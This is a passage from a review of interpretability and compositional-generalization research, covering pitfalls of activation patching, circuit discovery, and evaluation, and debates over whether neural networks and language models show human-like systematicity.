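A patch shows how a model behaves after a researcher edits its activations. Conclusions about the unedited model need further assumptions, for instance that the edit didn't switch on a part of the network that normally does nothing. Critics have found cases where such assumptions fail for learned directions and for circuits, and one case that casts doubt on the whole idea of matching a network to an algorithm.

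### Patching along a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch along a learned direction can change the output as predicted even when the unedited network doesn't use that direction. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes the three hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

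The first hidden number changes with the input but does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always 0. Only the third both changes with the input and affects the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two numbers, has the same effect. The base and source vectors have components of 0.71 and 3.54 in this direction, so the patch adds 2.83 times the direction, or (2, 2, 0), to the base vector. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Neither of the first two numbers carries the signal in the unedited network, but the patch works because the first differs between the inputs and the second affects the output.

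Transformers have many dimensions available for such combinations. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden numbers and maps them linearly to the 768 numbers of the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its hidden space have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in the indirect-object task, where GPT-2 small has to represent whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to learn one direction for this position in the MLP of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also split each direction into a part that the weights reading it map to zero and a part that they don't. The table shows the percentage of the logit difference in favour of the right name that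 each patch removed, and how often the model then gave the wrong name. At 100%, the two names have equal logits on average.

| What the researchers patched | Logit difference removed | Wrong name given |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
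| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing one direction inside the MLP activation removed almost half of the logit difference, although replacing the whole activation had no useful effect. Most of the direction's effect disappeared after removing the part of it that the rest of the model ignores, as expected if the patch had activated a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all its effect in the same test. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in almost any MLP layer between two components where one passes a feature to the other, and consider the residual stream a safer place to search.

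### The reply from the method's developers

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the misleading directions are part of the geometry of a network's representations, and that a good method should find them. (This is not the Wu who studied chains of variables.)

Wu and colleagues argued that the test also rejects directions that are clearly right. In the small network, the third hidden number has the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector as it is raises the output from 1 to only 1.8. Makelov and colleagues, however, patch along the line that the vector spans, which means stretching it to length one first, and this raises the output to 5. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that stretching would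 make the problem worse, but in this network it does the opposite. The misleading direction also passes the test after stretching, because the output depends on the hidden vector along only one line. The network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

Their objection to the GPT-2 result is stronger. The model gets 91.6% of the prompts right, and they regard a direction that changes 4% of its answers as a failure to find anything. The logit measure can also exaggerate a patch's effect. A patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure because circuits often spread a signal over several components, so three components with an effect of this size would together flip the answer.

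Wu and colleagues also criticized a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues learned a direction from a single pair of facts. A direction learned this way only has to produce the source prompt's answer, and would probably fail on any other fact.

The two groups agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2 small, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reached an interchange accuracy of 70%, and one in the MLP reached 4%. If the MLP direction affects the output only when patched, it is a real property of the network but not evidence that the network computes with a variable, whatever we call it.

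A learned linear map can also combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which this can happen. In one of its tasks, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Dormant pathways may also explain a puzzling result about model editing. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL looks up a fact, then changed the fact by adjusting the weights of an MLP layer. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that the same kind of edit also worked in layers where causal tracing had not located the fact, so locating a fact didn't show where to edit it.

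The edits in question add a matrix of the simplest possible kind, one of rank one, to a layer's weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is nearly equivalent to such an edit. Let $k$ be the layer's hidden activation on a prompt, $W$ the weights that turn it into the layer's output, and $v$ the direction. A patch that adds $c\,v$ to $k$ changes the output by $c\,Wv$. The edited weights

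$$W' = W + \frac{(c\,Wv)\,k^{\mathsf T}}{k^{\mathsf T}k}$$

give $W'k = Wk + c\,Wv$, which is the same output on that prompt. If $v$ works through a dormant pathway, so does the edit, and the layer need never have stored the fact.

Other researchers have since found that editing a single fact in a model often fails to change its answers about facts that follow from it. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, a model should also say that the tower is in Italy. If the model stored the location once and derived the country from it, one edit in the right place would be enough. This failure is poor evidence about how a model organizes its knowledge, because it could mean either that the model stores the two facts separately or that the edit acted through a dormant pathway.

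### Backups that hide a component's role

Patching can also miss components that matter, in part because later components that are normally inactive can make up for the loss of an earlier one. GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit has such backups, and McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that large models have them too. Researchers call this self-repair. It is possible because every component reads the residual stream, so removing one component's output changes what all the later ones receive.

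Suppose, with invented numbers, that head A directly contributes 2 to a logit difference of 3. When a researcher removes A, a later head compensates by adding 1.5, so the logit difference falls only to 2.5 and A appears to contribute 0.5. To measure A's direct contribution, the researcher can fix all later components at their values from the original run and remove only what A sends directly to the logits. The logit difference then falls to 1. The two results differ by 1.5, the amount the later head added.

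Self-repair complicates the claim that a component is necessary. A model may use a component on every ordinary prompt and still manage without it, because backup components take over when it is disabled. This is a bigger problem for studies that patch heads one at a time than for studies that disable heads cumulatively, as Yang and colleagues did with Llama-3.1 70B, because cumulative disabling eventually removes the backups too.

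It is also unclear whether backup components belong in a circuit, since they affect the model's behavior when other components are damaged but may do nothing otherwise. Wang and colleagues included them because completeness, one of their three criteria, covered everything the model could use for the task.

### Different circuits for one computation

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues listed every candidate explanation of some toy networks and found that several different circuits, and several different algorithms, could each satisfy the usual criteria. This challenges the common assumption that a task has a single circuit.

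Makou and colleagues found the same in real language models. They used the ACDC algorithm to extract circuits for their copying task, with the tokens to be copied drawn from four frequency bands in the training data, plus a mixed set as a control. They ran three extractions for each condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for different frequency bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger, but this does not show that the models copy rare words differently from common ones. Connections found for only one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most bands had in common reproduced at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Three extractions from the same band also gave three different circuits.

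The likely reason is redundancy. ACDC removes connections one by one. When two routes do the same job, it can drop either, so a small difference in the prompts determines which one remains. Makou and colleagues call the result phantom specialization.

A method that could not detect real differences would give the same result, so the study included a positive control. The control used small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt: copy a token from the prompt, or answer from a memorized table. Separate tests had confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these networks, and the procedure detected two mechanisms in those six. The procedure could still have missed a small amount of specialization in Pythia, or specialization by token position or inside a single component.

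This bears on the analogy tasks in Llama-3.1 70B, where the heads that mattered for one task mostly didn't matter for another. The small overlap suggests that the tasks use separate mechanisms, but a more direct test would be to check whether the heads found on one task can perform the other. Yang and colleagues scored every head instead of pruning the model down to a circuit, so the problem may be smaller in their case.

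### Different algorithms for one network

Patching can also fail to identify which algorithm a network uses. Suppose a hidden layer holds three numbers, a, b and c, separately, and the output adds them in a single step. One hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b and then adds c. We test this by patching along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) from the source (4, 5, 6) into the base (1, 2, 3). The vector becomes (4, 5, 3) and the output is 12, as the hypothesis predicts. A rival hypothesis is that the network first computes b + c and then adds a. Patching along (0, 0.71, 0.71) gives (1, 5, 6), and the output is again 12, which matches this hypothesis too.

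With a different source, such as (2, 4, 9), the outputs change to 9 and 14, but each still matches its hypothesis. Both hypotheses would score 100% on every pair of inputs, although this network never adds two of the numbers before adding the third. Geiger and colleagues' original test could distinguish x + y from y + z because it patched one fixed location, whereas a search that chooses its own direction finds both sums.

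*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that there can be many valid ways to map a given network onto a given algorithm. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. A stricter definition, constructive abstraction, requires each variable to have its own separate block of the network. But in the example above, each hypothesis can satisfy that definition on its own after a suitable rotation.

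A perfect interchange score for a sub-result such as a + b doesn't show that the network computes it as a separate step. Evidence about the order of computation helps, for example if the sub-result becomes decodable several layers before the answer.

### Maps that can fit anything

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations of the activation vector. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this limit, and a network might well store a variable along a curve. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network, so a match is no evidence of how the network works.

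The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs produce different activation vectors and that each layer's activations can produce any of the possible outputs. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy. In a network with random weights, the vectors are scrambled, but each still identifies its input. A sufficiently flexible map can therefore work out the input from the vector, calculate the algorithm's variable itself and store it in a few coordinates. After the swap, the map converts the result back into a vector that makes the network give the predicted answer. The network passes the test even though the map calculated the variable. A probe that is too powerful misleads in the same way.

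Experiments confirmed that this happens in practice:

- On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects are alike in being matched or mismatched, earlier work with rotations had found that the first layer was the easiest to align with the algorithm. That pattern vanished with more flexible maps, which also reached over 80% accuracy in untrained networks.
- On the indirect-object task, flexible maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100% in Pythia models with random weights.
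- They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the theorem but assumes that networks store information linearly. Researchers dispute how safe that assumption is. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small recurrent networks that do so, but reports no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although some features need more than one dimension.

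Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't fully prevent spurious findings either. *Parasite Features* reports that rotations failed to recover meaningful variables on harder tasks, and that adding a general linear map made the search more powerful but also more likely to find spurious pathways.

Sutter and colleagues offer no principled way to set the balance. They conclude that causal abstraction needs an explicit assumption about how models encode information, and leave finding the right one to future work. One of their results does suggest a control. The map needed for a perfect score became simpler as a Pythia model trained, so a researcher could compare the simplest map that works in a trained model with the simplest one that works in an untrained copy. If the two are about equally complex, the trained model's map is probably weak evidence about what the model learned.

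### Scores that depend on the test

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the rest of the model. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual scores can at least be used to pick the better of two circuits. They ran four automatic circuit-finding methods on four tasks with published circuits, including the indirect-object task, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method.

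The faithfulness score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the full model's. A separate check measured how often each circuit gave the model's own answer on new prompts (on one task, any correct answer). This check always replaced activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. The table gives the percentage of circuit pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse in the check. EAP and EAP-IG use versions of attribution patching, so they have some of the errors that Zhang and Wang measured. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep.

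| Discovery method | Rest replaced with other prompts' activations | Rest replaced with averages | Rest replaced with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

The first column is less alarming than it looks, because the preferred circuit was on average only one or two percentage points worse. The higher rates in the other columns show that different ways of replacing activations give different results, but not necessarily which is right, since the check used activations from other prompts. When the score used zeros, though, the preferred circuit could be much worse, by almost 12 points on average for Edge-SP.

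Changing the metric didn't help much. In the first condition, the score based on probabilities misjudged 18.0% of all pairs, compared with 16.4% for a score based on logit differences. Across all conditions, three metrics all rated the worse circuit as better in about 8% of comparisons.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to what they call context distortion. A circuit's components still read signals from outside the circuit, so when those signals change, the components no longer work under their usual conditions. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 misjudged pairs. In 96 of them, the better circuit then scored higher, on new prompts too. The search could try up to fifty combinations of signals per pair, so the result would be stronger evidence if we also knew how often the same search overturns a correct judgement.

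Published circuits also vary widely in how well they reproduce a model. In the same check, the indirect-object circuit matched GPT-2 small's answer on 99% of new prompts, while a circuit for completing Python documentation matched its model's answer on only 34%. An average can also hide failures. Makou and colleagues cite work by Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who found ordinary inputs on which the indirect-object circuit fails systematically.

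### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can check a discovery method by running it on a network whose mechanism is already known. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) provides small, partly artificial transformers whose true circuits are known. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) provides shared tests for methods that find circuits or causal variables.

On ten InterpBench tasks, Geng and colleagues found that the true circuits gave the full model's answer 97% to 100% of the time. On every task, circuits from EAP-IG did as well or slightly better on average. A circuit can therefore match the model better than the true circuit of the same size does, so agreement with the model can't identify the real mechanism. Low agreement can still reveal a poor circuit. On one task, circuits from plain EAP matched the model only 26% of the time, compared with 100% for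 EAP-IG.

The methods may also look better on artificial networks than they are. When the replacement activations came from other prompts, the score was wrong for 8.7% of pairs on InterpBench and 18.0% on the pretrained models. A method that fails on such a benchmark is hard to trust elsewhere, but one that succeeds may still fail on a model such as Llama.

### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

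In May 2026, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argued that most of these problems share a cause, because researchers report a score as proof of a mechanism without stating the assumptions that would make it one. For activation patching they list three:

- the components found account for every causal pathway;
- patching doesn't activate a parallel pathway;
- the metric measures the behaviour in question.

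They borrow the remedy from econometrics, where papers that make causal claims are expected to state the conditions under which those claims hold. Under their proposed rules, authors would declare whether a claim is causal, name and number its assumptions, test at least one assumption or specify what would count against it, and explain what changes if that assumption fails.

They examined ten well-known papers to show the need. None had a section on such assumptions, six discussed them in part, and none tested whether its causal claim could be false. Eight relied wholly or partly on a score in place of an argument. The two that clearly separated scores from assumptions, including the one by Makelov and colleagues, were critiques of methods.

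A larger audit, in which two people independently coded thirty papers, again found no section dedicated to assumptions. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't show a section in the body of a paper. They also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed assumptions at all (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu chose their papers deliberately and don't claim to estimate how common the problem is. Their case rests more on the logic of causal claims than on the counts, and the dormant pathway is a good example of an assumption that failed before anyone had written it down.

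### Claims and the controls they need

These objections are weaker for patches that copy a whole vector from a real prompt. Such a patch inserts an activation that the network does produce, so it is less likely than a patch along a learned direction to create a signal that the network never uses. The role-patching results in Llama-3.1 70B and the order-tag results in Llama-3-70B-Instruct rest mainly on copying whole vectors and head outputs, so they need fewer checks than findings that depend on learned directions.

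| Claim | Controls |
|---|---|
| An activation affects the output | Patch in both directions with activations from real prompts, and compare with random vectors of the same size |
| It carries a role and not an answer | Use prompt pairs for which the role predicts an answer that is wrong for both prompts |
| A learned direction is a variable the model uses | Test it on answers absent from training, drop the part that later weights ignore, and repeat the search in an untrained copy |
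| A component plays no part | Remove it together with possible backups, and measure its direct effect with later components fixed |
| Two tasks use different mechanisms | Run each circuit on the other task, and repeat the extraction several times |
| A circuit explains a behaviour | Use more than one kind of replacement, test both the circuit alone and the model without it, and predict errors on new inputs |

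Predicting a model's errors is valuable because researchers can test the predictions on the unedited model, where no patch can activate a dormant pathway, distort a component's context or trigger a backup. Gao and colleagues did this with one of their Python models, which has to close a list with "]" or, if the list is nested, with "]]". According to their analysis, one attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate nesting.

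If the model averages over the brackets, a long list should dilute the average and make a nested list look flat. The full model made this mistake on longer lists. Gao and colleagues then tried the same inputs on ordinary models of similar ability, whose circuits they hadn't traced, and those models often failed too. The shared error suggests that ordinary models also average over the brackets, though a different mechanism could fail on long lists too.

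## Behavioural tests and the comparison with human thought

Patching can show that a model represents roles and uses them on the prompts a researcher has chosen. Fodor and Pylyshyn's broader argument concerned every variant of a thought, including variants a person has never come across. To find out whether models resemble people in this respect, researchers also have to test how models behave on new combinations.

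Vegner and colleagues warn that a failure on such a test is as ambiguous as a success. A model that fails may lack systematic representations, or it may have them and be unable to use them. Developmental psychologists face the same difficulty with small children, who may fail a test because they are distracted or uninterested.

### Tests that withhold combinations

In SCAN, a dataset from 2018, a network must turn commands into actions, so that "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Its grammar has 13 words and allows 20,910 commands. In one version of the test, the network sees a word such as "run" only on its own during training and then has to handle "run twice and jump". Apart from embedded clauses, this is the strongest grade on Hadley's scale. Another version withholds a random share of the commands. Vegner and colleagues suspect that it is much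 easier, because even a random 2% of the commands probably contains every simple command in every position. Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues argued in 2018 that simple modelling tricks can achieve a good score on SCAN without structured representations.

COGS, which Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen published in 2020, asks a network to translate English sentences into logical formulas. The test sentences differ from the training sentences in five ways:

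| What changes | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A word's role | "hedgehog" only as subject | "hedgehog" as object |
| The form of the verb | Charlie blessed Emma | Lina was blessed |
| The type of verb | The cobra helped the dog | The cobra froze |
| The depth of embedding | Shallower sentences | Deeper sentences |
| The place of a modifier | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned |

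In the third row, the cobra acts in the training sentence but is acted on in the test sentence. Vegner and colleagues say that all five changes require strong systematicity.

Networks of the time did poorly on COGS, partly because of its notation. A 2023 revision, ReCOGS, removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and changed how variables are numbered, without changing the meaning of any sentence. The same models then did much better on new structures. *CompoST* (2025) cites failures of BERT and of convolutional networks on similar tests as evidence of a consistent difficulty across architectures. The ReCOGS result makes it hard to say how much of that difficulty comes from the networks. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which different tests of compositional generalization ranked the same modelling approaches differently.

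Accuracy doesn't show what a learner would have had to notice to succeed. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) tries to identify, for COGS, which words or structures a learner would have to treat as the same so that each withheld kind of sentence fits the training data.

All of these tests depend on knowing the training data, which outsiders can't inspect for commercial models. Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves. *COGITAO* (2025), a test built from visual transformations, has the same problem. It includes results for frontier models with five examples in the prompt, but only as a reference baseline.

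### Language models on familiar parts

Researchers can test whether a model that handles some parts together can handle more of them. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) built web tasks from ten basic modules, with 100 tasks for each number of components from three to eight. As the number of components rose from three to eight, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 85% to 19%, and GPT-4o-mini's from 97% to 46%.

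Each extra component is another chance to fail, so some decline is unsurprising. But if the components failed independently, 85% on three components would imply about 65% on eight, and 97% would imply about 92%. The actual drop is far larger, so the components seem to interfere with one another when they share a page. With the paper's own method, the two models reached 61% and 88% on eight components. It isn't clear whether the trouble came from the new combinations or just from longer pages and instructions, and both models are small.

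Zhang (2025), in *Comprehension Without Competence*, describes a gap between stating a rule and following it. When asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger. Yet it could explain how to compare decimals, and it got the same comparison right when using it as a worked example. Zhang attributes the gap to the transformer design and to training on next-token prediction, and so expects it to persist across model families and sizes. The tests covered models from the LLaMA2, Claude and GPT-4 families, without tools or written-out reasoning.

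Predictions of this kind have held up poorly, at least for behaviour. In *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) also hold that the limit is architectural, citing the persistent difficulty of ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which a system infers a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. On the second version, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% in July 2026.

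The new score removes one argument that neural networks can't do such tasks, but it isn't evidence of systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues point out that ARC's designers gave no systematic description of how they built the tasks, so there is no objective way to say which grade of systematicity a high score demonstrates. The circuit evidence comes from weaker models than GPT-5.6 Sol, such as GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1 70B, Gemma-3 27B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the roles and pointers found in them may or may not be related to its score.

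### Lake and Baroni's network

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a standard transformer on many small invented languages. In each language, some nonsense words name a colour and others transform the colours next to them. If "dax" means a red disc and "fep" means "show the preceding colour three times", then "dax fep" means three red discs. The network receives a few translated strings and must translate a new one. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it must infer each new language from the examples in its input, much as a language model learns a task from a prompt.

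People did the same task without special training. Lake and Baroni compared seven models with the human participants and concluded that only their own was both as systematic and as flexible as people. The symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid, and the ordinary neural networks were flexible but unsystematic. Lake and Baroni have published every human and machine response for three tasks, including an open-ended one.

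Two later papers dispute the claim. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) point out that a single systematic network wouldn't contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that a network could implement a symbol system. A training method that reliably produced systematic networks would contradict them, so the dispute depends on how reliable the method is.

Woydt and colleagues found that 179 of the 200 validation languages used a combination of rules that had already occurred among the 100,000 training languages, ignoring which word stood for which colour or operation. A model could therefore do well on these 179 languages by remembering combinations of rules and using the examples to identify what each word stood for.

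Goodale and Mascarenhas then looked for failures within the original test. The test uses three transforming words: "thrice" repeats a colour three times, "surround" puts one colour on both sides of another, and "after" swaps the strings on either side of it. One colour word appears in the examples only on its own. Goodale and Mascarenhas kept the examples, generated 100 new strings, and tested the network on each string under every assignment of nonsense words to meanings. The network got 51 strings right every time, 24 right some of the time, and 25 wrong every time.

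If blue is the colour that the examples show only on its own, "red surround blue after blue thrice" should give blue, blue, blue, red, blue, red. The network gave this answer in 46% of the runs, and in 64% when the researchers shuffled the examples. If answers that follow from a different grouping of the words also count, these figures rise to 70% and 86%. The network succeeded on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", and Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this contrast to understanding one sentence but not its rearrangement. The comparison is a little unfair, because the answer to the easier string is six blue discs, so mistakes in their order would not show.

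Two other results are harder to explain away. With the examples in their original order, the network got the difficult string right 62% of the time when the withheld colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, although the choice of colour shouldn't matter. And because the rules in training always produced between two and eight discs, the network couldn't learn a rule that repeated a colour nine times, or one that repeated it once, which leaves it unchanged. For rules outside the trained range, it couldn't even copy an answer already in its examples. When Goodale and Mascarenhas retrained it without rules of length four, it became unreliable on exactly that length.

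Woydt and colleagues found mistakes in the original test languages too. In the three worst of the 200 languages, the network translated only 41%, 52% and 54% of the strings correctly. In the worst one, it confused "twice" with "thrice". The only example of "twice" also contained "thrice", but a careful reader could have told them apart because the other examples made the meaning of "thrice" clear. Because these three languages are the worst cases, they don't show that such failures are typical.

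A defender might answer that people make mistakes too, and that a network needs only to be as systematic in practice as they are. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that they tested the version Lake and Baroni offered as purely rule-following, so its errors can't be explained as imitation of human mistakes. The best-performing version was trained on human responses to the same kind of task, so its resemblance to people isn't surprising. But Goodale and Mascarenhas never gave people the strings on which the network failed. They expect that anyone could fill in a missing rule for four repetitions. That is very plausible but untested, so the comparison lacks human data on those strings.

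The failures do undermine the claim that the method reliably produces systematicity. The circuit that Tang and colleagues traced in a network trained on a similar task helps explain these failures. It stored a function as an order of positions, and it failed when the function symbol moved to a position it had never occupied in training.

Goodale and Mascarenhas consider language models a natural test of whether much broader training does better, since these models learn from an enormous variety of text. They note that GPT-4 got only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but that figure comes from the supplement to the 2023 paper and isn't a guide to current models. Goodale and Mascarenhas's main objection would stand even if a network answered every string correctly, because they would still ask what in the theory explains why it does.

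### Structured representations without structured behaviour

McCoy and colleagues found evidence of structure inside models that seems to conflict with failures like these. They fitted a model's vectors with a formula that multiplies each filler's vector by its role's vector and adds up the products. They then used the formula to edit GPT-OSS-20B's activations. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the code for *polite* as a description of the object and added its code as a description of the subject. The model then behaved as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model's output changed as predicted 90.3% of the time on average.

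The formula also worked for pairs of role and filler that the researchers had left out when fitting it. For example, they might leave out every sentence with "scientist" as the subject, then test the formula on those sentences. If the model had a separate, unrelated vector for each pair, the formula could not predict the missing ones. With three left-out pairs in one input, it could at best assign the three remaining words to the three empty places at random, and would be right one time in six. The formula did much better than that for almost every network they tried.

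Networks often fail on new combinations, which is compatible with McCoy and colleagues' result. Their test left pairs out of the formula's training but not out of the network's, so it shows that the network's code is orderly for combinations it has had a chance to learn. The network could still have no sensible representation for a pair that was missing from its training, as their word2vec example illustrates. One could check whether transformers behave this way by fitting the formula to a small model on familiar pairs, then comparing the formula's predictions with the vectors the model computes for pairs withheld from its own training.

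A network can also compute the right parts for a new case without using them. Vegner and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Kobayashi and colleagues, who trained a transformer on a task whose answers depended on a combination of hidden variables. On combinations outside the training range, the variables could still be decoded from the network's activations, but the network didn't use them and failed. It succeeded once the researchers added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

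Full-scale language models have a similar gap. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open-weight base models, trained only to predict text, with post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. One task was to judge whether statements were true, including negated ones such as "Paris is not in Italy". Judging these requires combining a fact with "not", a small case of composition. Linear probes could decode the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models gave answers that didn't reflect it, a problem that post-training corrected.

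To locate the repair, Laubrock patched activations between two versions of the same model rather than between two prompts. From the middle layers onward, the activations at the tokens after the statement, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer, transferred the improvement. In earlier layers, the statement's tokens also contributed, strongly in one of the four models tested. Most of the error therefore lay in how the models read out the information.

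Post-training doesn't always help, and it made answers worse on average when the task was to tell whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A general tendency to answer "human" couldn't cause the wrong ranking, because it would shift the judgement of every text equally. Adding 2,000 labelled examples of news texts to the fine-tuning data improved the answers on newspaper and textbook passages, but inverted them on chat messages. Laubrock can't share these texts, so others can reproduce only the experiments with negated statements.

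Laubrock's results give some support to the defence from performance, which holds that a model has a competence it fails to show. Usually the only evidence for this claim is the failure itself, but here a probe shows that the information is present in the model, and patching shows where the model goes wrong in using it.

### How systematic are people?

The ABA and ABB patterns allow a fairly direct comparison with infants. Seven-month-olds could tell such patterns apart in Gary Marcus's experiments, and Llama-3.1 70B completes 95% of them. However, the experimenters inferred what the infants had learned from how long they attended to new sequences, rather than having them complete patterns. McCoy and colleagues also point out that language models receive orders of magnitude more language than children do, and suggest that learning as people do from so little data might require a built-in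 predisposition towards symbols.

The amount of training data a model needs is relevant because structure should reduce it. According to Vegner and colleagues, a systematic learner's need for data should grow in proportion to the number of concepts, whereas an unsystematic learner's should grow exponentially. They cite work on image generators in which the number of training steps needed for a new combination grew exponentially with its distance from the trained ones. Exoo and colleagues' small transformer is an intermediate case, since it learned to add pairs of numbers absent from its training data, but only after training on at least a quarter of all pairs.

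People also fall short of the ideal of reasoning by form alone. Psychologists have long known that people judge a syllogism partly by whether they believe its conclusion. Many accept "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers", though an argument of the same form would conclude that cows are flowers. Both arguments have true premises, and someone who judged them only by form would reject both.

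In a task with combinations of colours and animals, people learn a rule better when similar trials come in blocks than when the trials are mixed. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* reports the same advantage in a network that had trained on many related tasks. The network also generalized to combinations missing from its examples. Lake and Baroni found that perfectly systematic models matched their human participants poorly.

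None of this refutes Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose claim was about what people are able to think, not how they perform on a particular occasion. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that someone might react differently to two sentences of the same form just because of an unpleasant experience with a person called Bill. But if human errors don't count against human competence, a model's errors can't automatically count against the model's. Treating the two differently requires evidence about what causes the errors. A person who has trouble with a sentence containing three nested clauses can usually work it out with pen and paper, so limited memory is a good explanation. Limited memory doesn't explain why a network can repeat a colour eight times but fails when it has to repeat it only once.

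### Whether symbols guarantee systematicity

The 1988 argument assumes that a theory with structured symbols explains systematicity and a theory of networks doesn't. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa denied that a theory with structured symbols explains it. Eponon and colleagues recount his example of a Turing machine with the symbols John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reversed sentences. The machine is therefore not systematic, even though it builds its sentences from parts and their meanings depend on the parts and their arrangement.

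Rules that apply to their own output guarantee that a machine that can represent a sentence S can also represent "not S" and "not not S", but they don't guarantee that a machine that can represent John loving Mary can also represent Mary loving John.

Aizawa compared the missing explanation with a problem in ancient astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun. Ptolemy could account for this by assuming that the circles carrying these planets kept pace with the Sun, but nothing else in his system required it. In Copernicus's system, the planets appear near the Sun because they orbit closer to it than the Earth does. Saying that minds are networks with whatever extra property makes them systematic likewise adds an assumption that the rest of the theory doesn't require. Aizawa argued that the same is true of saying that minds are symbol systems with the right program.

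Goodale and Mascarenhas would answer that Aizawa's machine needs an extra restriction that systematic machines don't need. They also acknowledge that dissatisfaction with this appeal to defaults led Steven Phillips and William Wilson to propose a version of the symbolic theory, based on category theory, that singles out the systems that must be systematic.

Eponon and colleagues extend Aizawa's point to current AI. They argue that having a model write out its reasoning, or training it on human feedback, is an add-on like Ptolemy's, because the underlying theory of networks doesn't require the result. This argument seems hasty when applied to training data. What a network learns depends on its data as much as on its architecture, so the data belong in the basic theory. Li and Webb found that very different networks all came to use roles when the data were varied enough. A connectionist could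 say that no minds have arbitrary gaps because nobody grows up in a world that would produce them.

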